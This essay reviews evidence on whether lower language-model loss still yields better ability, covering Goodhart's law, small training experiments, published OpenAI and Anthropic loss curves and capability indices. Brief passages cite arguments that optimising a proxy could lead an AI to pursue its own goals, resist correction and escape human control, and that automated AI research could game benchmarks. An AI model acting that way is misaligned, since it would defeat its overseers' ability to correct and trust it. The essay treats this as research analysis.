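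Ruthenis is right about what the laws measure, but the essay names Goodhart's law without explaining how it would make perplexity and usefulness diverge. Two disappointing models are also weak evidence, because we would expect a small gain in ability if the fall in loss was small. Ruthenis doubted that AI would solve mathematics but conceded that, if it did, the rest of the forecast might be wrong. AI systems have since proved several famous conjectures, which counts against the essay's general pessimism, but less clearly against its claim about perplexity, because those systems did not rely on pretraining alone.

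*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) proposes a more specific reason why better prediction might not bring better problem-solving. For most tasks, the internet has descriptions, commentary and advice but no record of anyone performing the task. Learning to predict such text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. In Reed's example, a language model can write persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion without being able to win. Code is the main exception, because a program is itself text, and predicting it well involves much of the work of writing it.

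If this argument about misspecification is right, the gap should vary by subject. A lower loss on code or proofs should bring more useful ability than a lower loss on articles about negotiation. Reed probably overstates the contrast. The web also contains game records, court transcripts and arguments between people trying to persuade each other, and a model may learn to act partly from descriptions, as people do from textbooks. But the prediction is useful because researchers can test it by measuring loss separately for each kind of text.

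Reed's title refers to what might happen if AI systems took over AI research inside a data centre. Without access to real customers and problems, they would have to use benchmarks to judge whether each new model was better. Reed expects the scores to rise sharply while ability outside the laboratory lags behind. The essay's evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test in which models try to fix faults in real software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepts.

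That figure alone doesn't show a collapse. If maintainers always rejected half of the solutions the grader accepted, a rise in the score from 40% to 80% would still double the number of useful fixes, from 20 to 40 in every 100. This would be the benign case, in which a fixed share of each improvement carries over to the target. Reed's conclusion requires the rejected share to grow as scores rise. Benchmarks are also easier to game than loss, because developers can train on tasks that resemble them and a solution can satisfy a grader without being good.

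Maier and colleagues draw the most drastic conclusion from Goodhart's law. They note that the outcome of optimising a proxy depends on the tail of the proxy's error. Nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can measure that tail or predict the point at which the proxy will fail. They consider it plausible that strong optimisation of the proxy will, by default, work against the true goal. They expect this to end in an irreversible loss of human control if the system pursues goals of its own. They therefore call for a limit on optimisation, which developers could apply by stopping training early or restricting model size.

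We don't know how heavy the tail is, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that it is heavy. For prediction loss, the entropy floor rules out the worst case. Problem-solving is also easier to test than the target that concerns Maier and colleagues, which is everything a developer intends, including honesty and obedience. Those are hard to test in a system that might resist correction. Developers could give each new model unfamiliar problems and notice within months if further reductions in loss had stopped helping. By then they would have wasted some compute, but they could change course.

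### What a divergence would look like in the data

Regressional Goodhart almost certainly affects prediction loss already, but on its own it would only make ability grow more slowly than the fall in loss suggests. Extremal Goodhart would be more serious. Models may run out of new problem-solving skills that reduce loss substantially, so that most further improvement comes from learning trivia. Ability would then level off. It would be unlikely to rise and then fall, as the gold scores did, because memorizing more surnames doesn't usually make a model worse at algebra. Causal Goodhart is plausible whenever developers change their training data, and would be more plausible if they had a reason to make their loss figures look good.

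Each kind of divergence would leave different evidence. To look for extremal Goodhart, researchers could split the loss by type of token and compare the loss on answers to hard problems with the loss on names, punctuation and stock phrases. If the average loss keeps falling while the loss on the answers stays flat, better prediction of other tokens is driving the improvement. To look for causal Goodhart, they could compare two base models that were trained on different data but reached the same loss on the same documents. A large difference in ability would show that how a model reaches a given loss affects what it can do.

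The comparison should include weak models as well as strong ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result shows that among the best models alone, the correlation between loss and ability could be close to zero even in the benign case. Researchers should use new test problems and first give every base model the same brief further training, so that hidden skills show up in the results.

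## Controlled experiments on lower loss and better task performance

The most direct way to test whether loss predicts ability is to train many models that differ in only one or two respects, then compare their losses with their task scores. This is expensive, so nearly all such experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones. In some experiments, a model's loss almost completely determines its task performance, while in others the model with the higher loss does better. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what text the models learned from, how the researchers measured performance, and whether they tested the models before or after further training.

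### Equal loss on the same training text

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The models they trained themselves had up to about 420 million parameters and used two designs. Llama is a transformer, so it can use every earlier token directly when it predicts the next one. Mamba condenses the earlier text into a running summary of fixed size. For each checkpoint, the researchers measured the loss on general text and the task loss, which is the loss on the correct answer to a test question when the model has the question as context. As long as the training text stayed the same, nearly the same curve described both designs:

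task loss = K(text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ is the lowest loss that models trained on that text could reach on the general text, and E₂ is the lowest they could reach on the answers. K and κ are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. If κ is 1, equal falls in text loss bring equal falls in task loss. If κ is greater than 1, each further fall of the same size in text loss lowers task loss by less. Text loss can therefore predict task loss perfectly even while the slope between them shrinks.

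The curve moved a long way when the training text changed, but hardly at all with changes to the model's size, design or optimiser settings. The table compares models after about 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu contains web pages selected for educational value, C4 contains ordinary web pages, and the Pile contains books, papers, code and web pages.

| Training text | Design | Average loss on general text | Average task loss |
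|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text have similar text losses, and their task losses differ by at most 0.16. The Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu and the one trained on C4 also have almost the same text loss, but their task losses differ by 0.87.

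This supports a claim about task loss, which is narrower than "equal loss means equal ability". Task loss can fall without accuracy improving, because the probability of the right answer can rise a long way before it exceeds the probability of every wrong answer. For example, one Mamba model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, although its task loss followed the curve.

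Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) also measured accuracy in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. To find out how much a model gains from repeated or paraphrased text when fresh text runs out, they trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on text from a single collection, Dolma-3. Some models saw each document once, some saw the same documents up to 64 times, and others also trained on up to 16 paraphrases of each document. When the researchers plotted average accuracy on five tests against held-out loss, all the runs fell on one curve. The runs also fell on one curve when they plotted the loss on correct answers to maths, trivia and programming questions, which are too hard for models this small to answer reliably.

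These models reached the same loss in quite different ways, with no visible difference in their average performance. We would expect this if prediction and problem-solving draw on the same skills. But all the training text came from one collection, and averages can hide exceptions on individual tasks.

### Why the training text matters so much

The Mamba model trained on C4 has a loss of 3.17 on C4, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu has a loss of 3.66. A developer who ranked them by loss on ordinary web pages would choose the C4 model, which is worse at the tasks. About two thirds of its disadvantage comes from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, so educational pages may have taught the other model some of the material, or perhaps just the format of exam questions.

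The choice of text for measuring loss can also reverse a comparison between training collections. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined models that Samir Gadre and colleagues had trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another large collection. One test was HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage. When loss was measured on C4, the relationship between loss and HellaSwag score followed the same curve for both groups of models. When loss was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to score much higher at the same loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains far more code, and training on code lowers the loss on code without helping much with everyday scenes. On another test, which asks conversational questions about a passage, switching from C4 to code reversed which training collection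 looked better.

Developers change their training text all the time, and much of their progress comes from doing so. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Jerry Han tried to measure how much. They took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations of compute. They couldn't fairly compare the models by loss because the models had learned from different text, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

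At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. A model trained on the 2025 text therefore needed about a twelfth of the compute to match the score of one trained on the 2019 text. The 2019 collection was about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, developers could search the whole web and train a classifier to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

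So at this scale, most of the gain in efficiency came from changing the training text, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues had to hold fixed. Developers can still use loss to choose between two designs trained on the same text. But unless we know how the training text changed, loss is a much less reliable measure of progress over several years, including in the loss curves that companies publish. Causal Goodhart can make a model look better than it is, but loss can also understate a model's improvement, because training on more educational text can improve its answers without lowering its loss on ordinary web pages.

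Patel and Han warn that their split may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text hurts it a lot, whereas a large one can take in mediocre text and still learn from the rest. They also think the main value of better model recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which comparing small runs can't measure.

### Exceptions when the training text is the same

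Even when the text is held fixed, loss isn't always a good guide to task performance. The most important exception is mixture-of-experts models, which many leading developers now use. Each layer in these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Developers can therefore add parameters, in the form of more experts, without increasing the computation for each token.

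In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics. Adding experts steadily lowered the loss on training and held-out text, and scores on trivia questions and HellaSwag rose as the loss fell. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, also rose at first, but in some groups of models they then fell as more experts lowered the loss further. Among models with the same loss, those that used more experts for each token did better at maths.

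This experiment comes closer than any of the others to the divergence that Goodhart's law suggests. The extra experts gave the models more room to store facts, which lowered the loss, but past a certain point maths got worse. Neither reinforcement learning nor more computation when answering removed the pattern. However, the amount of text stayed the same while the number of parameters grew, so each added expert reduced the text per parameter. Maths ability was best at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas recall kept improving with more parameters. A developer could avoid much of the problem by adding text along with experts, or by using more experts for each token.

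Depth may matter in a similar way. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two transformers trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide one, with 64 layers, had a clearly lower training loss, but the narrow one, with 256 layers, did slightly better on tasks. Each layer adds a processing step, and maths problems may need more steps than trivia questions do. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested mostly knowledge and common sense, so they could easily have missed such a difference.

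Loss also fails to reflect some differences between models because the text used to measure it never requires the relevant skill. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on identical text, mostly in passages of about 8,000 tokens. They then gave every model the same extra training on long documents. On a test that used 32,000 tokens of context, scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Pretraining loss explained 29% of the variation, while a count of how many of four design choices each model had explained 67%. Each choice saves compute or makes training more stable, but it also limits how freely the model can use earlier text. The worst design still scored lower after 50 billion tokens of training on long documents than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion.

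As with hard reasoning, the average loss barely registers such a weakness, since few tokens depend on something thousands of tokens earlier.

An older experiment shows that models can differ in how well they perform new tasks even when their pretraining loss is almost as low as possible. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated artificial text from known probabilities, so they could calculate its entropy floor exactly. They trained networks with 2 million to 730 million parameters to fill in missing tokens until the loss was almost at the floor. The networks then gave nearly the same probabilities, but larger ones did better when adapted to new tasks. A single network also kept improving on those tasks when pretraining continued after its loss had stopped falling.

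Liu and colleagues attribute this to how networks organise information internally. Two networks can assign the same probability to every token, while one stores information in a form that is easier to reuse. The better networks tended to have parameters in flatter regions, where small changes hardly raise the loss, and the researchers proved that ordinary training favours such regions. If the same thing happens near the lowest achievable loss on real text, ability could keep rising after the loss had stopped falling, the opposite of the Goodhart prediction.

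### Single tasks, averages and noise

Besides comparing collections of text, Lourie and colleagues examined how closely individual scores follow loss. They looked at the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used and asked whether the score on each fitted a simple formula:

score = a·exp(c × loss) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) did. On the other 28, scores fell as loss fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy, or had no visible trend.

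Lower loss also helps on some tasks outside the 39%, such as those where scores stay near chance and then jump, though nobody could have forecast the jump by extending the earlier curve. Some irregularities come from the experiment rather than the models. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one set of models seemed to show no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range, while a set with a wider range showed the trend clearly. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study and improved smoothly in another, which used more answer choices.

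Averaging removes much of the noise. If each of 46 scores has an independent error of 3 points, their average has an error of about 0.4 points. This helps explain how Qin and colleagues could find a single curve for average performance even though scores on many individual tasks are erratic. The average is the more relevant measure for general problem-solving, but it is much less useful for forecasting one particular ability.

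Even average accuracy can be too noisy to separate similar models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained eight versions of a 150-million-parameter model on the same 75 million tokens. Ordinary training produced the highest loss, 4.000, and the lowest average accuracy, 41.0%. The other seven versions were trained with deliberately altered text, such as sentences in reverse order. Among these, the version with the lowest loss, 3.792, scored 42.9%, while one with a loss of 3.870 scored 43.3%.

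The second result means little, because 2 of the 2.3 points between the highest and lowest averages came from COPA, a test of cause and effect with only 100 questions. Ten more right answers were enough to produce those 2 points. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) similarly reports two models with 130 million parameters whose losses differed by 0.017. Their average accuracies were 41.7% and 42.0%, and models of this size are close to guessing on several of the seven tests. We can't tell from such results whether so small a difference in loss has any effect.

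Loss may also separate good models from bad ones while ranking similar models poorly. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) examines 90 checkpoints from several memory-saving training methods. Task scores predicted from perplexity alone had a correlation of about 0.87 with the actual scores. But the method with the lowest perplexity at every size scored lower than another method on several kinds of task. The correlation can still be high because, over a wide range of losses, it depends mostly on the large differences between models, while the ranking of the best methods depends on the small ones.

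### After further training

Nearly all of these comparisons test base models, so they don't show whether the model that predicts text better is also the better starting point for post-training. Researchers usually test this by fine-tuning, which means briefly training a base model on examples of a task.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. As pretraining increased from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion tokens, the base model kept improving on every task they tried. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version at following them and about 2% worse on school science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a version pretrained on half as much text.

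To find out why, the researchers trained much smaller models and added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so it can destroy part of what a heavily trained model has learned. At first, the gains from more pretraining outweigh this damage, but eventually the damage can grow faster than the gains. Smaller changes during fine-tuning reduce the damage but also limit how much the model learns at that stage.

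Weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, can produce a similar trade-off. Its usual value is 0.1. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters with different weight decay values, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, half of which involved written-out reasoning. For one model with a billion parameters, a value of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, 2.6088. Values of 0.3 and 1.0 gave higher losses, 2.6208 and 2.7064, but after fine-tuning both versions did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks than the 0.1 version.

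Lower loss still tended to go with better results in Han and colleagues' experiments, so these cases are exceptions. More weight decay also made it easier for a simple classifier to identify a text's topic from a model's internal activity. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, how a model organises information may affect what it can learn next, and the loss does not measure that organisation.

Fine-tuning can also erase differences between models. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026), models with very different perplexities scored similarly after fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of fairly simple language tests. GLUE may be too easy to show the difference, since a few examples can teach a weak model to sort sentences into categories. Nakamura and colleagues' maths results held after reinforcement learning, which suggests that harder tasks preserve more of the difference. *How Well Do Large-Scale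 Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Sagawa and Kojima, 2026) found some of the same problems in models trained on chemical formulas instead of ordinary text.

### How far small experiments carry

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, Llama-3-8B, an open model trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about 7 × 10^23 operations, some 70,000 times as many as Patel and Han's largest runs. Even Llama-3-8B is small by the standards of leading developers. We therefore can't use these experiments to predict how much ability the next fall in loss will bring at the frontier, but they can show which complications exist and, in several cases, whether size makes them better or worse.

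Some of the complications probably fade as models grow. Large models score well above chance, which makes their results less noisy, and are less sensitive to training settings. In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues picked settings at random and counted how often the loss came within 0.1 bits per character of the best. The share rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for those with 134 million. Han and colleagues found that in their largest model, the weight decay that gave the lowest loss also gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. They suggest that for very large models trained for a long time, a markedly lower loss may matter more than being easier to adapt.

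It is harder to say whether over-training will matter. Springer and colleagues saw no harm in models with 7 billion parameters, but those had trained on at most 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. In OLMo-1B, the harm began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter. Patel and Han estimate that the most heavily trained frontier models use up to 100 times the Chinchilla amount, which would be about 2,000 tokens per parameter. Some large models may be close to the threshold if it depends on this ratio, but they may be far from it if size itself protects a model.

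The weakness with long documents appeared in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to tiny models. Nakamura and colleagues' maths result is the one most worth repeating at a larger scale, because it separates stored knowledge from reasoning and most leading developers could run the test. In their experiments, models that used more parameters for each token could reach a lower loss before their maths got worse. But even in the largest models they tried, adding experts beyond a certain point lowered the loss and made the maths worse.

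## What loss and ability have done in frontier models

Commercial models are far larger than the ones in these experiments, and until November 2026 their developers almost never published the models' losses. People who wanted to know whether more pretraining still improved models had to judge by the finished products. In late 2024 and 2025, many concluded that the gains were shrinking.

### The apparent plateau of 2024 and 2025

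In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told an AI conference that pretraining as people knew it would end. Computing power kept growing, he said, but there was only one internet to train on. Two months later, GPT-4.5 seemed to support his view. It was OpenAI's largest model so far and cost developers 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token, yet many users found it only slightly better. GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5. That November, Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that the "age of scaling" was over and an age of research had begun. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do, because they generalised much worse than people.

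The disappointment had several possible explanations. Ruthenis thought that loss was still falling but that this no longer improved general ability much, which would be a gap in slope. If Sutskever was right about the shortage of text, loss itself would stop falling. OpenAI might also have had engineering trouble with larger training runs, or found that reinforcement learning was a better use of its compute. Or perhaps people were comparing GPT-4.5 with the wrong models. OpenAI had already released o1, which, unlike GPT-4.5, reasons at length before it answers.

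Only Ruthenis's explanation implies that better prediction had stopped being useful. To test it, somebody outside the companies needed to see the losses.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 and linked several levels of loss to abilities that appeared at them. The table combines the accounts in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026, in Chinese).

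| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Effective reasoning in written steps, which led to o1 and o3 |
| Below 0.8 | Later models | Transformative ability in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A later model | Solutions to long-open problems in mathematics |
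| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | New abilities that nobody yet knows how to test |

Raschka explains that the chart uses natural logarithms, so these figures are in nats per token. As the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. At a loss of 0.69, or one bit per token, that probability would be 50%.

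These differences look small for such a large change in ability, as we would expect from Gwern's argument about late training. But Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses after the fact. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The last row is a real forecast, but it will be hard to check because it names no particular ability.

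The curve does help with the plateau debate. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, with the exception of GPT-4.5, at about 0.88. This counts against Ruthenis's explanation that loss was falling without bringing ability, because at OpenAI in those years the loss itself had mostly stalled.

Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026 and had fallen a lot by GPT-6.2, so a shortage of text did not permanently stop it from improving. Raschka takes the loss curve as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing. He is right about 2026, but the curve was flat for a long time before then.

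### How sudden the fall was

Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham at the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. They excluded an unreleased internal model with a still lower loss. At the earlier rate, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years.

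The factor of seven is a rough estimate. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. At least seven of the models came out before 2026, so the steep line depends on at most six of them.

There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits to using a small amount of held-out text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is unlikely but possible. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokens covered 5% more text on average, equally good prediction would give a loss 5% higher, about 0.96 instead of 0.91. The chart would then hide a real improvement in 2023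 and 2024, and make the later acceleration look sharper than it was.

Even if the acceleration is real, it may have been a single burst of catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that this was common knowledge in the industry. The curve bends at about the time of a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied its accumulated research, and then quickly scaled up a few times with compute it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation until someone offers a better one. If gw is right, we shouldn't extend the steep line into 2027. Pachocki, however, expects that 2027 could bring an avalanche of new pretraining methods, partly because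 AI systems are starting to contribute ideas for them.

### Private code as the test text

OpenAI measured its losses on a fixed sample of its own code, not on general internet text. Because that code is mostly private, a model is unlikely to have memorised it from copies on the web. But the curve shows only how well the models predict one company's software.

The comparison of C4 with RedPajama suggested that a developer can lower a model's loss on code by training it on more code, without a matching gain on other tasks. Raschka lists the share of code in the training text among the things that large developers tune. OpenAI sells coding tools, so it had good reason to raise that share between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2, but nobody outside the company knows how much of the fall in loss a larger share of code would explain.

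The date of the sample matters too. Code from 2026 uses software libraries that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4, and a newer model will predict it better simply because its training data covers them. AI systems may also have written some of the code, in which case later models from the same family could predict it unusually well. A sample from 2022 would avoid both problems.

If Reed is right, code is also where lower loss helps most, so even a steep and lasting link between OpenAI's loss and its models' abilities would be weak evidence about other kinds of text.

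### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, it runs from the first Claude model to the company's latest internal systems. Anthropic measured loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared.

Techkoll reports that METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test texts, so a quirk of OpenAI's code sample probably doesn't fully explain the faster fall. Anthropic's steadier decline also supports gw's view that the earlier stall came from problems specific to OpenAI rather than a limit that every developer had reached.

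Larger training runs do not explain all of the progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had estimated, and Faisal reports that better algorithms have outpaced the growth in compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from scale and how much from better methods and data. The distinction matters because, in the small experiments, models that reached the same loss with different training text could differ greatly in ability.

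### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To compare these losses with ability, we need one measure of ability that covers both weak and strong models. The usual choice is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues base it on the idea behind chess ratings. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

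score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 scores 27%, one at 140 scores 50% and one at 150 scores 73%. A program finds the capability, difficulty and steepness values that best fit all the published scores at once. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both. The scale is arbitrary and gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

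Epoch AI fitted separate trends to reasoning models and other models, using those that were the best of their kind when released. The top score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models, the first of which were o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, and by 6 points a year among the others. Ability therefore started to grow more than twice as fast while the loss of OpenAI's models was barely changing.

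The cause of the change is less clear. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and the use of compute at answering time all grew over the same few months. The speed-up is clearest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so it may not extend to every kind of problem. Its date is also uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

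nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, has since looked at the companies separately. OpenAI's models account for the speed-up of 2024. Anthropic's had a similar one in late 2025, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best score rose by about 8 points in the nine months to November 2025 and by more than 12 in the next six and a half. Since each company sped up only once, nostalgebraist asks why we shouldn't regard Anthropic's speed-up as the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. If that is what happened, lower loss may have had little to do with it.

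### Similar loss, different ability

Kaplan makes several comparisons, including one of GPT-4o with o3. The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that the scores of 127 and 149 come from Anthropic's internal version of the index, which includes many private benchmarks. Epoch's public scores are close to them.

| Model | OpenAI's log-perplexity | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
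| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores about 20 points higher than GPT-4o, a gain that would take three years at the pace of the older trend. Faisal reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for what a model can do, but no maximum.

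GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score on Epoch's index. Because o3 had much more reinforcement learning, this comparison doesn't show that better prediction made GPT-4.5 worse. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison, since neither it nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 scores about 9 points higher. On the day of its release, GPT-4.5 was the best non-reasoning model Epoch had scored, about 2 points above the trend for such models, but it was about 5 points behind o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier. Critics reasonably called GPT-4.5 disappointing for its price, but its scores are weak evidence that lower loss had stopped helping.

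Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of loss. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a far cheaper model without long reasoning, which scored 137.5. OpenAI had evidently found other ways to improve its models since GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 probably benefited from some of them.

### A rough estimate of the slope

From these figures we can roughly estimate how many points on Epoch's index came with each fall in loss. The losses for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are approximate. Mowshowitz describes GPT-5.2's loss as close to GPT-4's and GPT-5.5's as similar to GPT-4.5's.

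| Comparison | Fall in loss | Rise in Epoch's index | Points per 0.01 of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (versions of June 2023) | 0.08 | 9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 0.03 | 9 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | About 0.03 | 5 | About 2 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | Almost none | 18 | – |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5 | Almost none | 21 | – |

The first three rows show no steady decline in the slope, but they do not establish that it was constant, because Epoch's scores for older models are uncertain by several points and every row includes whatever post-training added. The last two rows suggest that post-training can add far more than the differences among the first three.

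Loss fell most after GPT-5.5. It dropped by about 0.12 between GPT-5.5 and the model at 0.76, slightly more than it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5. If each 0.01 drop in loss adds 1.1 to 3 points to the ECI, lower loss alone should have added between 13 and 36 points. Epoch's published scores stop in August 2026, before GPT-6, but Techkoll reports that METR found no break in the ECI, or in METR's own index, to match the break in loss. If the ECI kept rising by 14 points a year, it gained only about 8 points between April and November 2026, including the gains from reinforcement learning.

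Loss fell much faster than before, while measured ability improved at the same rate. This appears to be the best evidence so far that the slope has shrunk, but there are at least three other explanations.

The first is that lower loss took over from another source of progress, better written reasoning. In a research note of 5 December 2026, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens. A model that reasons in writing can correct a mistake or try another approach, and getting better at this raises benchmark scores even if the base model's loss hardly changes. Pachocki notes that written reasoning does not lower perplexity. At OpenAI, better reasoning may have driven most of the gains from o1 to GPT-5.2, and lower loss may have driven more of them since, so that the total rose steadily. METR describes its notes as less thoroughly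 reviewed than its reports, and this one offers only a possible explanation. Researchers could test it by giving the models of 2025 and 2026 hard questions to answer without reasoning in writing first. If the note is right, scores on this test should have jumped in 2026.

Alternatively, the models may have become better at predicting code but not other text. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the models' losses on several kinds of text.

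The benchmarks may also be too easy to show the change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Near the top of the S-shaped curve, further ability barely raises a model's score. In the earlier example, going from 130 to 140 points adds 23 percentage points to the benchmark score, but going from 170 to 180 adds only 3. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

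### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems have no such ceiling. They are also the best available test of whether a model can do something unlike its training text, because that text cannot contain the answer. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The equations describe the flow of fluids, and mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. Live Science (September 2026) reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that about 10,000 AI agents proved in 88 hours that it can, under a smooth outside force, and that a computer checked the proof. In December OpenAI announced that an AI model had also disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about four-dimensional spheres.

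GPT-4 produced no results like these, so it is hard to argue that ability levelled off as loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76. The results also weaken the case that the slope has shrunk, because the step from exam questions to famous open problems may be much larger than an 8-point gain on an index suggests.

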